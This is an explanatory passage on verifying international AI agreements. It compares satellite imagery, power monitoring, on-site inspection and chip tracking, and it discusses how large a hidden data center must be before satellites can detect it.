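*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. Countries can use some of them unilaterally, while others depend on access for inspectors or on agreements about the hardware. Satellite images need no permission from the country being observed, which is their main advantage over meters and inspections. A government can therefore use them before any agreement exists, or after the other side has expelled the inspectors.

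Most proposals use outside evidence to look for secret sites and leave counting the chips to on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellites and five include power monitoring. They group satellites and power monitoring with methods for finding hidden capacity, and inspectors with methods for controlling known facilities. Four of the proposals also use devices, such as power or network sensors, attached to the equipment inside monitored facilities.

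Baker and colleagues give imagery a smaller role. They describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images are among 15 supplementary methods that they consider too limited in scope or too easy to evade. They prefer to account for chips rather than electricity because electricity has many other uses.

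Supplementary evidence can still make cheating harder. Hiding a data center from satellites takes extra work and more people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. At a data center, inspectors could also record the ratings of the transformers and chillers during these visits, which would remove much of the error in later estimates from images.

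Outside evidence gets weaker as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can generally detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size usually has cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a small building. A site of about 1 MW has air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kW, the whole site fits in a 12-meter container.

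The 10 MW figure comes from one open study, in which an image classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only to finding sites, so an analyst who already knows the location of a 5 MW site may still be able to estimate its capacity.

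The 30,000 chips missing from the declared site in the earlier example would need about 63 MW of IT power if they were all running in one place. Satellites would probably detect a site that large if it weren't concealed. The chips could be much harder to find if they were spread over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment, even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for the buildings that house them.
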